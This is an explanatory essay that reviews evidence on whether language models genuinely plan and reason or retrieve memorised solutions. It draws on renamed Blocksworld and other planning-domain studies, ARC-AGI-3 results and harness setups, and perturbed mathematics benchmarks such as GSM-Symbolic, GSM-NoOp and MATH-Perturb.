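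Not knowing what the renamed words stood for can't explain GPT-4's whole drop on the Mystery problems. In one test, the prompt included a complete dictionary, which explained for instance that "Harmony" means the hand is empty. The prompt also suggested that GPT-4 translate the problem into blocks and translate the plan back afterwards. Language models are good at translation, so GPT-4 should have come close to its usual 35%, but it reached 10%. However, GPT-4 had to translate, plan and translate back within one answer, and a model could fail to combine these steps even if it does more than retrieve plans.

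*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a failure that fits retrieval better than planning. When a model trained on planning problems with ordinary names was tested on obfuscated Blocksworld, it reverted to the original vocabulary, even when the prompt supplied the first action of the plan.

People struggle with disguised problems too. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people move disks between pegs. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologists John Hayes, Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky studied versions with the same structure but a different story. People took less than two minutes on average to solve the three-disk puzzle, but about half an hour when the story was about monsters changing the sizes of globes. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved the monster version in half the time when they could manipulate it on a screen instead of using pencil and paper. The slower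 times don't show that people only retrieve solutions.

Renaming the problems mainly made these people slower. A model that answers directly can't take longer, so the same difficulty would show up as wrong answers. o1-preview could take longer, and it did, but it seemed to have a limit on the length of its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

The group's human baseline covers only the original names, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the words themselves. Fifty people each attempted one Blocksworld problem. Of these, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans used the fewest possible actions. An earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that participants practised on an example first and received a bonus for a valid plan. They did far better than GPT-4, though not as well as o1-preview later did. Testing a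 similar group on the Mystery version would be cheap and useful.

A partial drop like o1-preview's is especially hard to interpret. A model that only matched familiar words should score about zero on random strings, and one that applied the rules perfectly should lose nothing. o1-preview may have retrieved some plans and worked out others, or it may have applied the rules throughout but slipped more often when the names were strange. Small slips add up quickly. If a model gets each action right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a plan of eight actions is valid with probability $p^8$. This gives:

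| | Original names: valid plans | Implied $p$ | Misleading words: valid plans | Implied $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.88 | 0.17% | 0.45 |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 0.997 | 52.8% | 0.92 |

On this rough model, o1-preview would lose almost half of its plans if it got one action in 13 wrong instead of one in 360. GPT-4 would have to get more than half of its actions wrong, which is hard to attribute to occasional slips. The model is too simple to explain everything, since it predicts that o1-preview would solve around 90% of the longer ordinary problems, when o1-preview actually solved 23.6%. But it shows that a fairly small loss of reliability can cause a large drop in valid plans.

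High scores on renamed problems would be ambiguous as well. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different names, so a model that recognised its structure could translate it and apply the table rule. In a published example, o1-preview's answer lists the facts each action needs, adds and removes in the Mystery vocabulary, without mentioning blocks. OpenAI hid the reasoning trace, so outsiders can't tell whether o1-preview translated the problem there. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by testing models on many domains, as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) did with GPT-5.

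## How well do the newest models plan in renamed and unfamiliar domains?

In 2026, Corrêa and colleagues followed up that work with newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and searched Gemini's reasoning traces for signs that it recognised the renamed domains. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many are far larger than anything in *PlanBench*. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks instead of five, and LAMA's longest plan for them had 1,194 actions.

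Each model received the PDDL files for a problem, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes, but no solved example from the same domain to adapt. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a planning program and run it. The validator VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners, LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition (DecStar and Scorpion Maidu), attempted the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each.

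The researchers then replaced every name in the problems with a random string and tested the models again. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360. The names don't affect how the planners perform.

| | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
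| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1, an ordinary language model from April 2025, solved a few problems with familiar names and none when the names were changed, as earlier models had. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 152 of the renamed problems. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause of the improvement.

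The new models can also write very long plans without a mistake. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 actions for a lift problem. The rough model in the previous section implied that o1-preview made an error in about one action in 360. At that rate, a plan as long as GPT-5's would be valid less than 1% of the time.

### Where Gemini beat the planners

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 problems, and it depends on the mix of domains:

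| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
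| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini solved 45 more problems than the planner Scorpion Maidu across four of these domains and 34 fewer across the other four. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. The results therefore support the claim that Gemini rivals the best planners, but don't establish that it is better.

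Gemini did best in domains that a person could solve with a simple rule. In Spanner, the agent walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Picking up every spanner on the way always works. Many classical planners find this hard because their heuristics ignore that actions can make facts false, so a used spanner still counts as usable. The heuristics therefore treat one spanner as enough for all the nuts and don't guide the planner to collect the rest before it is too late to go back. LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 Spanner problems, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45.

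A simple rule isn't always enough, though. In Miconic, carrying the passengers one at a time always works, and all three planners solved every problem, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. The problems have up to 470 passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions, so Gemini may well have used a correct method and made mistakes while writing out the plan.

Small differences in the table mean little because each model had only one attempt per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with the original ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld. Random names are very unlikely to help, so these gains are probably chance variation between runs. Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 problems out of 245 with random names. That is in the expected direction, but much smaller than o1-preview's drop from 97.8% to 52.8% on much easier problems.

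### Did Gemini see through the new names?

Renaming removes familiarity only if the model doesn't recognize the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized it. For example, given a problem in which something pushes objects around a grid, it identified Sokoban from the structure alone. In its traces, it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

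Once Gemini has identified a domain, it can draw on anything it has read about it. If this explained its high score, it should have lost far more problems in the domains it didn't identify. It lost seven in each group:

| | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four domains that Gemini identified | 104 | 97 | −7 (6.7%) |
| Four domains that Gemini never identified | 141 | 134 | −7 (5.0%) |

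So Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't seem to need a domain's name, or words such as "sandwich" and "passenger", to plan in it. It also can't have been recalling complete plans for these problems, because the researchers had only just generated them. The sceptics' best evidence was that models failed when familiar problems had unfamiliar names, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro this failure has nearly disappeared.

The evidence that Gemini didn't recognise the other four domains is weaker than it looks, because it depends on what the traces mention. A network might match a renamed domain to one from its training data without writing the name. The traces may also be incomplete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Google's public interface gave them only a high-level summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. If Corrêa and colleagues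 received similar summaries, Gemini could have named Childsnack in text they never saw.

Training on similar problems is a bigger worry. The individual problems were new, but all eight domains have been public since at least 2023. Planning problems also suit reinforcement learning well, since a short program can generate them in any quantity and VAL can check the answers. A developer could give every training problem random names with almost no extra work. Google hasn't said whether it did anything like this. If it did, Kambhampati's revised account would predict Gemini's results, because training would have compiled the verifier's signal into the model.

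Gemini may also have used a rule specific to each domain, and sometimes did so openly, as with the table rule in Blocksworld. Simple rules also exist for Childsnack (keep the allergen-free ingredients for the children who need them), Miconic and Spanner. These three domains account for 125 of the 141 problems it solved in domains it never identified. A model that works out such a rule from a list of meaningless actions has done much more than retrieve a plan, though it hasn't necessarily searched. But we can't tell from a score whether the model worked out the rule or learned it in training.

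Sokoban is more informative because it is PSPACE-complete, so almost certainly no quick rule solves every problem. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban problems with the original names and 14 with random ones. This is some evidence of search, although the problems range from one box to 78, and Gemini may have solved mostly small ones.

Other models relied much more on names. In Corrêa and colleagues' results, renaming reduced the number of problems GPT-5 solved from 73 to 43 in the four domains that Gemini identified, and from 132 to 109 in the rest. DeepSeek R1 fell from 50 to 12 and from 107 to 81. The four domains include Blocksworld and Sokoban, which are famous, so familiar words may have helped these models most there. But these domains were also harder for the models to begin with, so any extra difficulty might have made them fail more problems. The argument from renaming still has some force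 for these models.

### Cost and shortest plans

The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds when they could solve a problem, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems, although part of the increase may come from writing out long random strings.

Rovers is the models' clearest weakness. LAMA solved 34 of the 45 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16, GPT-5 solved 14 and DeepSeek R1 solved nine. A Rovers problem can involve up to 29 rovers, each of which may have to travel, take samples or images and transmit the data. Gemini solved only one fewer problem when the names were replaced with random ones, so unfamiliar words don't explain why this domain was hard.

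Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be as short as possible. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well a model finds these shortest plans. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules, one solved example, and large Blocksworld problems in which the goal mentions only some of the blocks. They also turned each problem into an equivalent one about a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The table became a "root node", the hand became a "transfer node" that can hold one point at a time, and unstacking a block became detaching a point that has nothing below it. This changes the whole description of the problem as well as its names.

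In most of the problems, no tower contained more than one of the blocks in the goal. The length of the shortest plan is then easy to calculate. If $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$ at the start, it is

$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2(|T| - 1).$$

Each block in the way has to go to the table, which takes two actions, and then stacking each goal block except the lowest takes two actions. In one 50-block problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16, so the shortest plan has $2 \times (7 + 3) + 2 \times (2 - 1) = 22$ actions.

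Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. It also found them for the graph version, but began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. LAMA began to have difficulty at around 25 goal blocks. A version of A*, a search method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems.

The comparison is much less fair to the planners than the one by Corrêa and colleagues, because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem. A fixed rule also finds the shortest plan for these problems: clear each goal block, then build the tower. The rule works because each starting tower contains at most one goal block, so the deadlocks that make shortest Blocksworld plans hard to find don't arise.

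Bohnet and colleagues also tried problems with two goal blocks in each tower, where the rule no longer gives the shortest plan. Gemini still produced valid plans about 58% of the time, as it had with one goal block per tower. But it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the problems, down from 21%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues say Gemini seems to fall back on a less efficient way of clearing the blocks.

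The 21% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's plans were optimal whenever it succeeded. If 58% of plans were valid and only 21% were as short as possible, most of the valid plans must have been longer than necessary.

Successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, regardless of problem size. This fits a model that works through a procedure one step at a time, since a search that compared many alternatives would usually need more work per action as the number of blocks grew. Bohnet and colleagues favour this explanation but say they can't rule out that Gemini just repeats a pattern. In either case, Gemini appears very good at carrying out a suitable rule and much worse at finding the shortest plan when the rule doesn't fit.

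### October 2026 studies of older models

Two studies from October 2026 give a much less favourable picture, but neither tested a recent model.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model that Alibaba released in September 2024. It used 40 small Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens:

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
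|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

Qwen wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow, but it never refused to answer. The same problems appeared at every level, so the number of blocks and the length of the shortest plan can't explain the fall from 27 solved problems to 16. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring levels could easily be due to chance.

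Qwen's success rate fell gradually, which we wouldn't expect on a simple version of the retrieval view. If Qwen had found its plans only by recognising the familiar vocabulary, it should have solved almost nothing once all the names had gone, but it still solved 40%. This result is weak evidence about the newest models either way, because Qwen solved about 41% fewer problems after the renaming, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer on a set of far larger problems.

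Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from mid-2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, from around the start of 2025. They chose models without reasoning training because other researchers had proposed the study's prompting methods and agent designs for such models. Reasoning models already do part of what these methods add.

The 50 tasks were written in ordinary English, and ten were unsolvable. Three of the five domains were standard, including Blocksworld. The other two, assigning internet traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds, were new. The action names kept their meaning, but random strings replaced the objects' names in the standard domains.

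Each model first worked offline, writing a complete plan in advance. It then worked online, taking one action at a time. Before any action, it could ask for the current state of the world, but an action the rules didn't allow ended the attempt. GPT-4o had the best offline result, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks with chain-of-thought prompting. It also had the best online result, 40%.

Working online shouldn't make these tasks harder. An agent can read the whole task with four queries, write the same plan it would have written offline, and then carry it out. This approach provably does at least as well as offline planning if the agent has enough moves, and every successful offline plan fit within the move limit. So the drop must come from how the agents worked. They usually chose one action at a time without a complete plan, and only 7.3% of their actions came directly after a check of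 the state. Most online attempts at solvable tasks ended with a forbidden action.

The models recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Even this rate may overstate their ability, because 13 of the 22 offline successes came from a single task in which a robot had no way of picking anything up.

The study also tested Tree of Thoughts, an explicit search in which a program asks a model for several possible continuations of a plan, has the model score them, and keeps the best. It used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly, and it lowered success for three of the four models. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 57.5% to 42.5%. Searching doesn't help much if the model often misjudges which partial plans are promising or which actions are allowed.

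The two new domains were not systematically harder than the standard ones, which is some evidence against the view that models rely on having read about a domain. It would be useful to know how Gemini 3.1 Pro or a later model does on those domains and on the unsolvable tasks.

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reports even worse plans from a set of models tested on *PlanBench*-style problems. Among plans with at least one action, an average of 3.55 actions could be carried out before the first error, while the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action broke a rule. In the paper's worked example, Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, began by trying to pick up a block from the table when the block wasn't on the table.

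Armony and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that the models track the state while writing a plan. That seems right for a model that breaks a rule with its first action. But an average over several models is weak evidence about the strongest ones, and it would be hard to write a valid plan of several hundred actions without tracking the state in some way.

### ARC-AGI-3

All the tests described so far give the model the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March, instead uses unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The games use no language and require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist. People could solve all of the games, but the best models at launch scored under 1%.

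Two months later the scores were no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. After reviewing 160 recorded games, the foundation identified three common kinds of failure. In one, a model understood the local effect of an action but formed a wrong picture of how the game worked. A model with that problem will plan badly however well it can search, because it is planning with the wrong rules.

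Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in early July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month, and 99.95% for GPT-6 at the start of September. However, these scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself between moves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

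OpenAI had pushed for something like the adapted setup. In July 2026, its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that commercial developers normally tune this software to each model, whereas ARC Prize's was intentionally generic. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet mostly accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all of a company's customers. ARC Prize now reports results for both setups.

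Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard-setup scores from early December for three of the models below. GPT-6 Astra's standard score is from September and comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | Standard setup | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

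The large gap between the columns suggests that many of the remaining failures happen because the model loses track of what it has already worked out. A person who had to rely on their own brief notes after every move would probably struggle too.

GPT-6 Astra was also efficient, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the adapted setup of ARC Prize's tests. The human results came from about 500 members of the public. Random trial and error would take far more actions. Once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it generally needed about as many actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

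Astra's notes contain plans in the ordinary sense. For each game, Astra made up a shorthand to record where things were, what the controls did and what it intended to do next. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Astra could not have looked up the rules behind this plan, since the game doesn't state them.

These results are hard to explain as retrieval of stored plans. They fit the sceptics' broader account somewhat better, because developers could have trained their models on many similar games. ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games, and anyone can write more in the same style. The games also have fixed rules, clear goals and no randomness, so ARC Prize warns that they leave out much real-world complexity. Even so, Astra worked out the rules of a new world and then acted efficiently on them, while the agents built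 on GPT-4o rarely checked the state of a world whose rules they had been given.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in an experimental setup that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and compared their predictions with what happened. In other games, it wrote search algorithms and planners. This search is explicit because it runs as ordinary, readable code, but it replaces search that the model would otherwise have to do in its trace or inside the network.

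## Do models still solve mathematics problems that have been altered or are new?

Researchers have also applied the idea behind renamed planning problems to mathematics. They take a problem that a model has probably seen, change something in it, and check whether the model still gets the right answer. A worked solution is much like a plan, since each step must be allowed when it is taken and the last must reach the goal.

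There are three main ways to alter a problem. The irrelevant clause in this table comes from a published test, and the other two changes are made up to match it:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New names and numbers | Maya picks 31 plums on Monday and 47 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she picks twice as many as on Monday. How many does she have? | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
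| Irrelevant clause | As the original, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. | Still 190 |
| Edit that breaks the method | As the original, but on Sunday Oliver picks twice his daily average for the three days. | 306 |

In the last version, the average includes Sunday's kiwis, so the solver has no known number to double. If Oliver picks $S$ kiwis on Sunday, then $S = 2(44 + 58 + S)/3$, which gives $S = 204$.

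A model that has memorised the answer to a problem will fail when the names and numbers are changed, but one that has memorised the procedure will not. Adding an irrelevant clause exposes a model that uses every number it is given in its calculation. Changing the problem so that the usual method no longer works exposes a model that recognises the type of problem and applies the usual steps without checking that they fit.

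### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. It was a standard test of language models for years, so its questions may well have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tried to measure how much this mattered. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They then tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before every question.

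They also made versions with extra clauses. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes ($31). The hardest version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10 ($18). A separate set, GSM-NoOp, adds one clause that makes no difference to the answer. These are the percentages that five of the models got right:

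| | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching questions to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning. Changing the numbers in a problem affected the models' performance more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

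But when both names and numbers were changed, most models' scores fell by only a few points, and GPT-4o's hardly fell. According to the paper's summary, every model's score dropped, but its results show small gains for o1-mini and one version of Llama 3 8B. For five models, the basic and instruction-tuned versions have identical scores on the altered questions, so there were probably fewer than 25 separate tests.

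Adding relevant clauses to the problems lowered the small models' accuracy far more. This is consistent with pattern matching, but a model that reasons unreliably would also have more chances to make a mistake on a longer problem. o1-preview, the strongest model tested, was hardly affected.

### Could the drops be chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on the altered sets with its one score on the original questions, and treated the original score as exact. Gemma 2 9B's 50 scores averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3 points, which pins down the average to within about half a point. Almost any difference from 87% will then look statistically significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, objected that the original score is uncertain as well, because it comes from only 100 questions. If a model can answer 80%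 of questions like these, then on 100 of them its score has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8 points either way. Most of the drops that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported were between 3 and 8 points.

That calculation is a bit unfair to the Apple group, because the altered questions come from the same 100 originals, so a lucky choice of easy questions would raise both scores. A fairer check treats the original set as one more set made from the templates and compares its score with the others. Gemma 2 9B's 87% on the original set is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the altered sets, which is hard to attribute to luck. GPT-4o-mini's drop from 95% to 91.7% is only 1.6 standard deviations.

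Scores fell in 22 of the 25 cases, but this is weaker evidence of a real effect than it looks, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the altered ones, nearly every model's score would have dropped, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

The original questions may be easier because their numbers are smaller. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they kept the numbers close to the original range, though they had to widen it a little to get enough versions of each question. They checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. This small difference compounds over several calculations. If a solution takes four calculations and any error ruins it, 95.7% of solutions would be free of calculation errors on GSM8K and 93.4% on the altered questions,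 which would account for about 2 points of Gemma's 8-point gap.

In May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the original models and measured the effect of the numbers directly. They modelled the probability $p$ of a correct answer as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2\gamma + u_q.$$

Here $V$ is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ lets each of the 100 questions have its own difficulty. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so it rises by about one for every extra digit. It is 3.4 for the kiwi problem and would be 5.4 with 440 and 580 kiwis.

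Without the $\gamma$ term, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change on the altered questions. The altered questions had larger numbers overall, contrary to what the Apple group had said, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program so that a computer would do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant in any of these formats.

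Eight significant results in 20 tests is still more than chance would produce, since a 5% threshold should give about one false alarm. A test based on 100 original questions can also miss a real drop of a few points. Some small models from 2023 and 2024 probably got slightly worse when the names and numbers changed, but this does not show that language models in general can't reason.

The Apple group added a reply to a later version of their paper. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a grade-school question will get every version of it right, so there should be no chance variation to allow for. If $o$ is the original question and $x$ is the same question with only the names changed, a true reasoner should have

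$$P(x \text{ correct} \mid o \text{ correct}) = 1.$$

Gemma 2 9B falls short of this.

This reply replaces the claim that scores drop with the claim that models are inconsistent. The second claim is better supported, but inconsistency isn't specific to retrieval, since a model that reasons and sometimes makes mistakes would also be inconsistent, as people are. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people vary and say they believe the variation is extremely small, but they didn't test any people.

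### Irrelevant clauses

GSM-NoOp adds an irrelevant clause to each problem, and the resulting drops in accuracy are much too large to be chance. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. On a problem about counting kiwis, both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones, although their size was irrelevant, and answered 185 instead of 190. Several of the models did no better when all eight worked examples in the prompt were other versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause.

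Some of these questions are confusing, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the comparison depends on it. o1-preview made a clear error on another question, which asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. It took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

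*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, reran the test in March 2026 and tried to separate the confusing clauses from the irrelevant ones. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses in the same style, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of these to be truly irrelevant. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original paper. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop indistinguishable from zero.

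The post tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper came out. That version stopped failing once the clauses changed, so progress since 2024 can't fully explain the better results. The post concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that the questioner mentioned the extra fact for a reason.

I̶t̶ The filter may also have made the test too easy.

A language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and it may have rejected exactly the ones that mislead language models. One rejected clause said that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, a price that a careful person would ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the same clauses as irrelevant and GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is far from clear. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either model's set of clauses, which is some reassurance, but having people answer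 the questions would be a much better check.

### Edits that break the usual method

GSM-Symbolic leaves the method of solution alone, so a model that had memorised the method would pass. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, went further. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students edit each problem twice. One edit kept the original method valid and the other broke it. Both edits were as small as possible and changed the answer. The models could not run code, because a brute-force program would have solved many of the problems. These are the percentages correct for five of the 18 models:

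| | Original | Method still works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The results of MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, illustrate what memorisation looks like. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set. On versions of the training problems that were altered but could still be solved by the same method, its score fell from 32% to 7%, while o1-mini's fell only from 93.9% to 93.3%.

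All the models have more trouble with edits that make the original method fail. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in order, and the first and third must each sit beside the second. The second presenter must then be in the middle, which happens a third of the time when the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited problem right in half of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its mistakes, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

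Huang and colleagues describe a new form of memorisation, in which a model remembers a technique and applies it without checking whether it fits the problem. They examined 20 errors on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and estimated that this memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could make its performance worse, because the model sometimes followed the example too closely.

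This is decent evidence that models retrieve methods, but retrieval doesn't explain most of the results. Even if the 40% applied to all of o1-mini's errors on these problems, it would account for under 9% of the problems. The rest of the drop may be because the edited problems are harder. The students often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for brute force. To separate difficulty from memorisation, the researchers would have needed equally hard problems that don't resemble well-known ones.

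The scores also rule out the crudest kind of retrieval for the stronger models. Huang and colleagues used a standard text-similarity search to look up each edited problem among the 279 originals, and it nearly always ranked the right original first, even when the edit meant the original solution method no longer worked. A program that returned the stored answer to the most similar problem would get almost everything wrong, whereas o1-mini got 78.5% right.

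### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tests for the consistency that the Apple group demanded. It has 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, and none of them meets the Apple group's standard for a true reasoner.

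Arithmetic explains much of that gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, so the 86% doesn't require any special weakness on reworded questions. Kelly and colleagues also built the test to find failures, keeping an initial question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

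Most of the errors also don't support the retrieval argument, because 73% of them are errors of visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in an image would get the answer wrong however well it reasoned. The test does show that the best models still make occasional mistakes on things most people find trivial, which matters to a user who needs every answer to be right, regardless of how the models work.

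### Problems nobody had solved

The original version of an altered problem might be in the training data, but an open problem has no known solution for a model to retrieve. Open problems used to be useless as a test because models couldn't solve them.

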